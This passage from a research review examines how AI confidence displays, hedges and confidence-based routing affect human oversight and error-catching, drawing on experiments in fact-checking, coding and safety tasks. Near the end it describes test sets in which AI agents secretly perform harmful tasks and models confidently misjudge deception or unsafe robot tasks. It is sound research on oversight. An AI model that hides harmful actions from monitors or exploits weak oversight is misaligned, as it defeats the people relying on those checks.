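The second stage avoids this problem. About 2,000 new participants judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without, and the researchers assigned the statements at random. The table shows how much less people checked when they could see the estimates.

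| AI's probability that the statement is true | Used an outside source | Clicked the search link | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −7.4 points | −3.9 points | −4.4 seconds |
| 25% to 75% | −2.9 points | −1.9 points | −1.0 seconds |
| Above 75% | −10.6 points | −8.0 points | −7.0 seconds |
| All statements | −6.4 points | −4.6 points | −3.7 seconds |

The evidence that confident estimates reduce checking is good, but the effect is moderate. Without the estimates, people took an average of 48 seconds and said they used an outside source for 69% of statements. With the estimates, they said they used one for 63%.

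The same people gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Whenever the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, participants in the first stage would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. A confident AI can therefore make people check less even when they trust it too little.

To find out why people underused the estimates, Agarwal and colleagues first used the statements shown without an AI estimate to measure how informative people's own research was at each level of effort. They could then estimate how people combined that research with the AI's estimate, and compare the result with Bayes' rule.

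The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule amounts to adding the two sources' log odds with a weight of 1 each. In a simple version of the model, participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. In the earlier example, the fact-checker was 70% sure a sentence was inaccurate, and the AI was 90% sure it was accurate. With these weights, the fact-checker would put the probability that the sentence is accurate at 60% instead of 79%.

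Most of the lost accuracy came from people's overconfidence in their own evidence. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the low weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1 points. Professional radiologists in an earlier study led by Agarwal had the opposite problem, giving their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26.

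The reduced effort did little harm. When the AI put the probability below 25%, people's own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often than it would have without the estimate. When the AI put it above 75%, the drop was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. However, this calculation assumes that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture every effect the AI's estimate had on people's research. It would miss someone who spent as long on the same page but read it less critically.

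The AI was also calibrated, and participants knew it, so they were right by the checking formula to spend less effort on its confident answers. Agarwal and colleagues even recommend letting the AI decide those cases alone (discussed in a later section). The experiment didn't test an overconfident AI. People would probably cut their effort just as much with one, because they would see the same numbers, but they would miss more errors.

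### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

An overseer who skips a check can still say "I don't know" instead of approving the answer. But in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people almost stopped saying this when the AI gave them wrong advice.

The questions were about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because language models often invent answers to them. In the first experiment, people said they didn't know (or gave no real answer) 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people's average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

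The researchers then tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The instructions mentioned this rule only once, and it made no significant difference to how often people declined. The next experiment, with 843 people, repeated the rule at every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
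|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Incentives made people with AI more accurate, probably because they asked for its advice less often (on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3). But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Based on the figures in the table, people with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question when money was at stake, while people without it lost about half a cent. Declining every question would have cost nothing. So making errors more costly changed behaviour in the direction the formula predicts, but not nearly enough.

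These experiments tested the effect of having access to an AI's advice, and none varied the confidence displayed with it. They therefore can't show how much less people would check an answer marked 95% than one marked 60%. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere. The results are still relevant to confidence because people may take a plain answer as a confident one, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' study of capital cities.

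### Checks that miss the error

People who do check may still not find the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a bug that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a hidden bug that the tests missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

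Participants fixed the hidden bug in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the bug. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

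The researchers also traced where each attempt failed.

| What happened when participants missed or didn't fix the hidden bug | Tasks |
|---|---|
| They ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They looked for a specific problem, but not the right one | 5 |
| They produced a result that exposed the bug but misread it | 5 |
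| They recognised the bug but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence of the bug, so they had nothing to weigh against the agent's work. But they made at least one extra check in all but six. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the hidden bug made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

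A check that can't find the error may still make an overseer more confident. Suppose 15% of an AI's answers are wrong and an overseer's check finds nothing. If the check catches 80% of errors, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to 3%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still 14%. An overseer who mistakes the weak check for the strong one will be far too confident when approving the answer.

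After the first round, participants saw how their programs had done, and their checks then seem to have improved. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of tasks), but the share who recognised the hidden bug rose from 31% to 54%. Practice could also explain some of that increase. Participants' average confidence hardly changed.

Programming skill helped too. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden bugs, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The share fixed also ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rates may not apply to other software. The agent didn't state its confidence, but passing the tests may have had a similar effect. One participant assumed that the program was correct because it had passed.

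### Checking in ordinary conversations

If confident wording discourages checking, people should question confident chatbot answers less. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, tested this on 489,283 real chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. A language model classified each message as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Of the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

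Confident wording made no clear difference to checking. After adjusting for topic, answer length, AI model and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 0.96 times as high for answers with confident wording as for those without it (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.08 times as high. Uncertain wording went with slightly more checking, with a ratio of checking to accepting 1.10 times as high.

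This is weaker evidence than the fact-checking experiment, because nobody assigned the wording at random. Chatbots may sound confident on questions where users see less need to check or already know enough to object. The researchers also didn't measure whether the answers were right. They couldn't see whether a user opened another website before replying, so the study can't rule out that confidence reduces checking outside the conversation.

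It does suggest that checking is often inconvenient. Almost 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, though the automatic detector probably overcounted these. Only 1.3% contained a web address. Most users who wanted to check a claim would have had to ask for a source or find one themselves, which increases the effort of checking in the formula.

### When errors are rare

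An accurate AI gives overseers few errors to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers in routine screening than in that session. Lijo's model shows that checking less can make sense when errors are rare, but that is a weak justification here because missing a cancer does so much harm.

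Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible reasons people miss rare targets. They may stop searching sooner, require stronger evidence before they report a target, or direct less of their attention to things that look like one. Simple remedies have mostly failed. People still missed too many rare targets when researchers showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at or made them wait before answering.

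Adding targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among L-like shapes, with the T present in 10% of displays. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 displays with feedback, either all or half of which contained a T. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find similar-looking targets. An organisation could likewise plant known AI errors among an overseer's cases, but the planted errors would probably have to resemble the AI's real ones, including kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

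Having several people check each case may not solve the problem either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that both individuals and groups missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more judgments didn't help. If each of three people independently misses 60% of targets, a majority vote misses about 65%.

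None of these experiments tested whether people miss more of an AI advisor's errors because the errors are rare. *The message matters* and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* examine how radiologists can best use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, given that few patients have cancer. But in that setting it is the cancers that are rare, and the software's mistakes may be common.

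Research on people who monitor automated systems comes closer to answering this question. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they noticed fewer failures than people who did the task by hand.

In the coding study, participants fixed a hidden bug in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a program that had visibly failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct program in between. A visible error may make people more alert, but perhaps only until the next correct answer. However, those 11 tasks came from just six people, and overall, participants fixed hidden bugs about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

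## Which ways of showing confidence help people find errors?

An AI can show its confidence as a percentage, a label such as "high", a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or colour on the words it is less sure of. Many studies of these displays measure only whether people trust the AI or agree with it. To judge a display for oversight, studies need to measure whether it helps people catch the AI's errors and how it affects their use of right answers.

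Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A display raises the catch rate by *g* percentage points, but lowers people's accuracy by *l* points on the cases where the AI is right. If missing an error is *m* times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the display is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*) × *m* × *g* > *a* × *l*.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. If a display makes people reject an extra 1 percentage point of the right answers, it must make them reject more than 9 extra points of the wrong ones to help overall. A display that makes people equally wary of every answer will therefore do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

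### Numbers and labels

The simplest experiment is to switch the confidence display on for some people and off for others. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, did this with 135 people, who each sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". For each image, they answered, saw an AI's advice, answered again and then saw the correct answer. The AI's top choice appeared in green when the display was off, while all 16 categories appeared in shades of green, darker for higher confidence, when it was on. Each person got advice from one of three AIs, one worse than people at the task, one about as good and one better.

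Showing people the AI's confidence raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with the best AI, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. If people were right 70% of the time without the display, they would be right 73% of the time with the best AI's confidence shown and 64% with the worst AI's. People also switched answers less often when they could see the best AI's confidence, and more often when they could see the worst AI's. The researchers suspect that the worst AI's poor calibration misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy.

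Both effects are less certain than they look. The analysis adjusted for how blurred each image was, but not for each person answering 192 times. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have produced differences of this size. The shaded display also showed the AI's second and third choices, not just its confidence in the first. The researchers didn't separately analyze the cases where the AI was wrong, so the effect on the catch rate is unknown.

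*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) has the same gap, but its groups were much larger, at about 380 people each. Participants answered ten questions, saw a language model's answer with or without its stated confidence, and answered again. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points with the stated confidence and 6 points without it. People's confidence in their own answers rose by 16 points with it and 11 without. Afterwards, they overestimated their accuracy by about 15 points with it and 9 without. Showing the AI's confidence therefore raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, and an overconfident overseer is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

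People disagree about what confidence percentages mean. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

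People can interpret a confidence score for a whole answer in two ways, which lead to different decisions. Suppose an AI gives an answer containing 20 claims and states 85% confidence. Someone who thinks this means 85% of the claims are accurate will expect three false claims and look for them. If they instead take it as the probability that the whole answer is right, they will see only a 15% chance of any error and may reasonably skip the check.

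Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But in an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that people trusted percentages slightly less than labels. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a label in a speech bubble, icons of sources, icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing.

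The researchers asked people to rate how accurate the answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings did not differ significantly between any two formats, or between any format and showing no confidence. Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw some statement of confidence, answers with high confidence scored 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The AI's stated confidence and the answer's correctness therefore had similarly small effects on ratings, about 0.15 points each.

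The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start the drug at five times the usual dose, yet on average people rated wrong answers as closer to accurate than inaccurate. The experiment can't show which format helps people catch errors, because it measured only impressions and participants didn't have to accept or reject any answer.

Labels influenced decisions in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, but every participant saw them, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

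### Phrases

Phrases are even less precise than labels. In the capital-city test by Zhou and colleagues, 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% relied on one that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Only 25 people took part, so the gap between these near-synonyms is a difference of eight people. The test measured only whether people relied on the answers, not whether they caught errors.

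*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether such phrases help people catch errors. In 2023, the researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Participants could search the web, and most also saw an answer with links, taken earlier from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

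One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge (an expression of doubt) to a random half of the answers, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. One of these groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

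| What people saw | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 78% |
| AI without hedges | 33% | 89% |
| AI with first-person hedges on half its answers | 48% | 90% |
| AI with impersonal hedges on half its answers | 40% | 89% |

First-person hedges raised the catch rate by 15 points and didn't appear to make people less accurate when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had about half the effect, and their effect on overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. But people without AI still caught far more errors, probably because 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI without hedges.

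The wording may matter because each version suggests a different reason for the doubt. When asked why the AI sounded unsure, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted. "It's not clear" can sound like a fact about medicine, so a reader may see little point in looking for a better answer.

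It seems odd that random hedges helped at all. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group suggests why.

| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52% | 89% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 44% | 93% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48% | 83% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 33% | 95% |

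People in the first-person group caught more errors even in the unhedged answers (44%, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge). An AI that sometimes expresses doubt in the first person may make people warier of everything it says. People in the impersonal group seem to have been more cautious only about the hedged answers, where their caution also led them to reject more correct ones.

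General caution helped overall because the AI was wrong half the time. By the test at the start of this section, people did 15 points better on wrong answers and 12 points worse on right ones when the AI used an impersonal hedge, compared with the same group's results on unhedged answers. If an AI was right 90% of the time and hedged at random, hedging would be worthwhile only if missing an error was at least about seven times as bad as rejecting a right answer. The researchers also hadn't planned in advance to split the results by whether the AI was right, so that analysis was exploratory.

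People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system again, at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that helped people catch the most errors.

### Hedging the right answers

A hedge should help more if it appears mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people and recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks one from a set of similar pieces and places it. Participants read the exchange and chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right.

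| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

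With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, because the AI often repeated their instruction back and gave them nothing to compare it with. A precise description helped a lot even without hedges, and adding hedges on wrong moves helped further. With both, people did about as well as when they could see the board.

The researchers used the right answers to place those hedges, which a real system couldn't do. In a more realistic version, they had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the estimates were spread over many pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, a hedge was almost no help in identifying errors. For the 13 right moves with a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

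The test at the start of this section shows how much the placement of hedges matters. If the changes in the table held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, adding the well-placed hedges to the description would be worthwhile when missing an error is at least twice as bad as rejecting a right move. Adding hedges based on the model's own uncertainty would be worthwhile only when missing an error is at least 24 times as bad. The second figure is very rough because neither of the differences behind it was statistically significant.

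Well-placed hedges may be achievable. A hedge that appears on half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones has an AUROC of 0.75, while the model's own uncertainty about its moves had an AUROC of only about 0.55. But 0.75 is within the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions, so on some tasks a developer could already place hedges about that well overall. Some of those hedges would still appear on right answers, unlike the experiment's well-placed hedges.

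Current models don't hedge this well by default. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging barely distinguished the two (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). Even among the unhedged answers, 40% were wrong. Developers would do better to add hedges based on a separate confidence estimate, such as Jain and colleagues' measure of agreement between repeated answers.

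### Marks inside the text

A single confidence score or phrase for a long answer can't show which part is doubtful, so some displays colour individual words. They usually mark the tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model gave a low probability as it wrote. But this probability measures how likely the model was to choose that token, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "doctor" may be marked in a true sentence because "physician" was also probable, and a false date may go unmarked because the model gave it a high probability.

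An early test, in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), marked confidence only for the figures in answers from a search tool built on GPT-3. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, cite this experiment as evidence that highlighting reduces over-reliance. But one task was favourable to highlighting, because the tool often gave wrong figures and the display often marked them as low confidence.

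*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing an AI's uncertainty. In a design modelled on Kim and colleagues' study, 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with an AI that was again wrong on four. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw the answer as a diagram of claims and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open the AI's links or use a search panel.

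| Uncertainty display | Catch rate | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 83% |
| Whole answer | 45% | 77% |
| Reasoning steps | 48% | 82% |
| Individual words | 43% | 89% |

No display improved the catch rate. Shading individual words raised people's overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, by about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Perhaps people took the many unshaded words as confirmed. Each catch rate comes from only 192 answers, so five-point differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

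People shown the diagram of reasoning steps opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty display, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. The size of the drop in link-clicking is doubtful, because this group's rate is only 12% to 20% in another of the paper's analyses. Villavicencio and colleagues present the drop as a risk, since people were relying on the AI's account of its own doubts. But the diagram group searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), while people without a display showed no significant difference. The two groups caught errors at the same rate. People shown the diagram may have been better at choosing which answers to check, but that would be a gain only if it left them time to check those answers more thoroughly.

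The bar for the whole answer is most like the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, but it didn't reproduce their benefit. The scores may explain this, because the researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. The three displays also calculated uncertainty in different ways, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of any difference between them comes from the level of detail.

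Bo and colleagues compared word highlighting with two other ways of getting people to question advice from GPT-4o, using 400 participants. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, each time before and after seeing the advice. One group saw uncertain words highlighted, with tokens in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if below about 61%. Another saw the same reminder to verify the information under every answer. A third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

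The next table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Didn't adopt wrong advice | Adopted right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 66% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Answer only implied | 63% | 58% |

The middle column overstates the catch rate, because only 36% of first answers were right and many people who resisted wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own.

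Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice. It also seems to have made them less likely to follow right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. The drop was clearer with the bean jars, where the share of people who fully adopted a helpful estimate fell from 47% to 30% with highlighting, while the share who fully adopted an unhelpful one fell from 32% to 23%. People with highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people with plain advice did. Highlighting seems to have made people trust the AI less without showing them where it was wrong.

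The reminder to verify did best on the logic questions, which is surprising because it was identical on every answer and so couldn't point to the wrong ones. It might have prompted people to reread the argument. But it didn't produce the same benefit with the bean jars, and its result on the logic questions, one of many comparisons, was only just statistically significant. The reminder is easy to add, but the researchers expect people to stop noticing it over time, and this will probably happen to an overseer who sees it hundreds of times a day.

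Marking words led to more agreement in one experiment and less in the other. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants had already committed to an answer, so the red marking gave them a reason to keep it. The medical participants had no answer of their own to defend. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but the tasks and interfaces also differed, and neither experiment tested this explanation.

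### Explaining why the AI is unsure

Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what a confidence score was based on. An explanation could show an overseer what to check. A fact-checker who sees only "70% confident" has to search the whole answer, but one who sees "the two sources give different opening dates for the bridge" can go straight to the date.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which Sun (2026) included in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, tested generated explanations of this kind. The study used 40 claims, each shown with an AI's verdict, its numerical certainty and two pieces of evidence. Twelve people compared three explanations of the AI's uncertainty for each claim they saw, rating how helpful, consistent and free of repetition the explanations were.

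The raters mostly disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, 11 of the 12 agreement scores were below 0.1, so a preference for one kind of explanation is weak evidence that overseers in general would find it helpful. The raters also judged the explanations themselves, so their ratings don't show whether reading one helps a person notice a wrong verdict.

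Explanations may persuade people instead of alerting them to errors. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Explaining the AI's uncertainty might also reduce reliance on wrong answers by showing people a specific conflict, but a fluent account of its doubts could make the AI seem careful and therefore trustworthy. An experiment would have to measure the catch rate to show which effect is larger.

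### The formats compared

Unless otherwise noted, the table shows the effect of adding each format to the same advice. The tasks and baselines differ, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

| Format | What it shows | Effect when the AI is wrong | Effect when the AI is right | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded options | Confidence in every possible answer | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Weak: small groups, and the overall effect depended on the AI |
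| Score for the whole answer | One number or bar | Catch rate 48% → 45%, no clear change | Accuracy 83% → 77%, no clear change | Weak: one experiment with a poor confidence signal |
| High, medium or low label | A rough level of confidence | People kept more right answers with low labels than with high ones | People rejected most corrections that had low labels | Fair on direction, but no comparison with unlabelled advice |
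| First-person hedge, placed at random | "I'm not sure, but…" | Catch rate 33% → 48% | Accuracy 89% → 90% | Fair: 404 people across all groups, but an exploratory split and an AI that was wrong half the time |
| Impersonal hedge, placed at random | "It's not clear, but…" | Catch rate 33% → 40% | No change from 89% | Weak: overall effect not significant |
| Hedge on wrong answers only | Doubt where the AI is known to be wrong | Wrong moves accepted 57% → 36% | Right moves accepted 79% → 74% | Fair, but a real system can't place hedges this well |
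| Hedge from the model's own uncertainty | Doubt where the model reports it | Wrong moves accepted 57% → 50%, not significant | Right moves accepted 79% → 60%, not significant | Weak: the signal barely identified errors |
| Marked words | Words the model found improbable | Catch rate 48% → 43% in one study; resistance to wrong advice 44% → 62% in another | Accuracy 83% → 89% in one; use of right advice 66% → 52% in the other | Weak and conflicting |
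| Marked reasoning steps | A score for each argument | No change from 48% | Accuracy 83% → 82% | Weak: one experiment, with less checking |
| Fixed reminder | The same warning on every answer | Resistance to wrong advice 44% → 56% | Use of right advice 66% → 71% | Weak: helped on one task of two |
| Explanation of uncertainty | Why the AI is unsure | Not measured | Not measured | None on catching errors |

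## Should confidence decide which cases people review?

An organisation that can't have a person check every answer can use the AI's confidence to choose which answers people see. Researchers call this routing. Routing changes the overseer's job, because overseers can't catch errors in cases they never see.

### How routing works

The AI first answers every case and gives each answer a confidence. The organisation sets a threshold, such as 70%. Above it, the AI's answer stands. Below it, people decide. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, accuracy changes by

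gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases).

Suppose people decide 20% of cases and get 75% of them right, where the AI would have got 60% right. Overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points.

Sending people the cases where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold improves overall accuracy only if two conditions hold. The AI must be clearly less accurate on those cases than on the rest, and people must be more accurate than the AI on them. People who are less accurate than the AI overall can still meet the second condition, but only if the cases that are hard for the AI are less hard for them.

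### A gain in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues found that both conditions held for their fact-checking task. Working alone, the AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Online raters without AI help averaged 75.1%, and their majority rating for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided every sentence on which the AI's confidence, measured as the agreement among its repeated runs, was 0.62 or lower.

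The next table splits the sentences at that threshold. The middle column and the error counts follow from the published figures by simple arithmetic.

| | Confidence 0.62 or lower | Confidence above 0.62 | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 280 | 1,638 | 1,918 |
| AI right | 60.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| Majority of raters right | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| AI errors | 111 | 125 | 236 |

People did worse on the low-confidence sentences too, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. If the researchers had sent people 280 randomly chosen sentences instead, accuracy would have fallen by about a point, because people were less accurate than the AI overall.

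The gain of 1.6 points may be slightly overstated. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, and they list not having a separate set for choosing the threshold as a key limitation. However, routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds. In a later round with the same threshold and sentences but more practised raters, routing reached 90.3%.

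Routing also left 125 of the AI's 236 errors, or 53%, in sentences that no person reviewed, so even perfect reviewers could have caught only the other 47%. Single raters working without AI correctly judged 61.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong. At that rate, reviewers would catch about 68 errors, or 29% of the total.

Sending people the other 1,638 sentences would not clearly be an improvement. If they caught half of the 125 errors there, their overall accuracy on those sentences implies that they would also replace about 229 right answers with wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 3.7 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Routing was therefore the better choice for a company that just wants accurate labels, but it may not be for an overseer whose job is to stop serious errors.

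### Two less favourable tests

Jain later led two projects that tried routing on a wider range of tasks, and neither found much gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used material ranging from graduate-level science questions to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They set thresholds on 634 questions and tested them on another 952. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the raters' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%.

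That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't distinguish the gain from zero.

The second condition mostly failed here. On 122 test questions where the AI's confidence was among its lowest, the raters' majority answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's answer 37.7%, so people had no advantage. Across the whole test, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect router, which always picks a right answer whenever people or the AI had one, would have reached about 78% accuracy.

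The first condition failed on the deception transcripts, where all 39 of the confidence measures Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. One set showed AI agents doing ordinary office work, some of which were also secretly carrying out a harmful task. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these while remaining highly confident. In two of the three deception sets, people and the AI also tended to make different mistakes, so people had more to add there than on most other tasks, but the AI's confidence could not be used to choose which transcripts to send them.

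Shi and colleagues then built a larger suite of 3,957 safety-related items, with judgments from 416 raters. The items asked, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. The researchers chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes, so people should have had plenty to correct. The plurality vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have scored 78%.

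Real routers achieved almost none of this. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pairing. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, even though the researchers chose the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination.

This average rests on a demanding comparison, because it sets routing against the better of people and the AI, and an organisation often won't know in advance which will do better on a given task. The average also includes poor confidence measures that nobody would choose. When confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers and all the test items were pooled, two of the routing rules beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points, a statistically significant difference.

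But both of those rules also use the raters' confidence, so people have to answer every question first and routing saves them no work. A plain threshold on Sonnet's own confidence gained 0.7 points, which was not significant. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted threshold was so low that people decided only 54 of 3,163 questions. They corrected 15 of the 418 AI errors they could have corrected if the right questions had been routed to them.

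The household-robot tasks show how this can go wrong. On 39 unsafe tasks that the raters correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked. The router treated this agreement as high confidence and kept Sonnet's answer, so the robot would have carried out the task. The same happened with Gemini on 18 tasks. Repeating a question reveals errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the model makes every time.

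Shi and colleagues also tried routing by content, using a language model to predict from each question whether a person or the AI would answer it better. On average, this did no better than the AI alone. On the robot and deception tasks, it also missed many of the corrections that routing by confidence missed.

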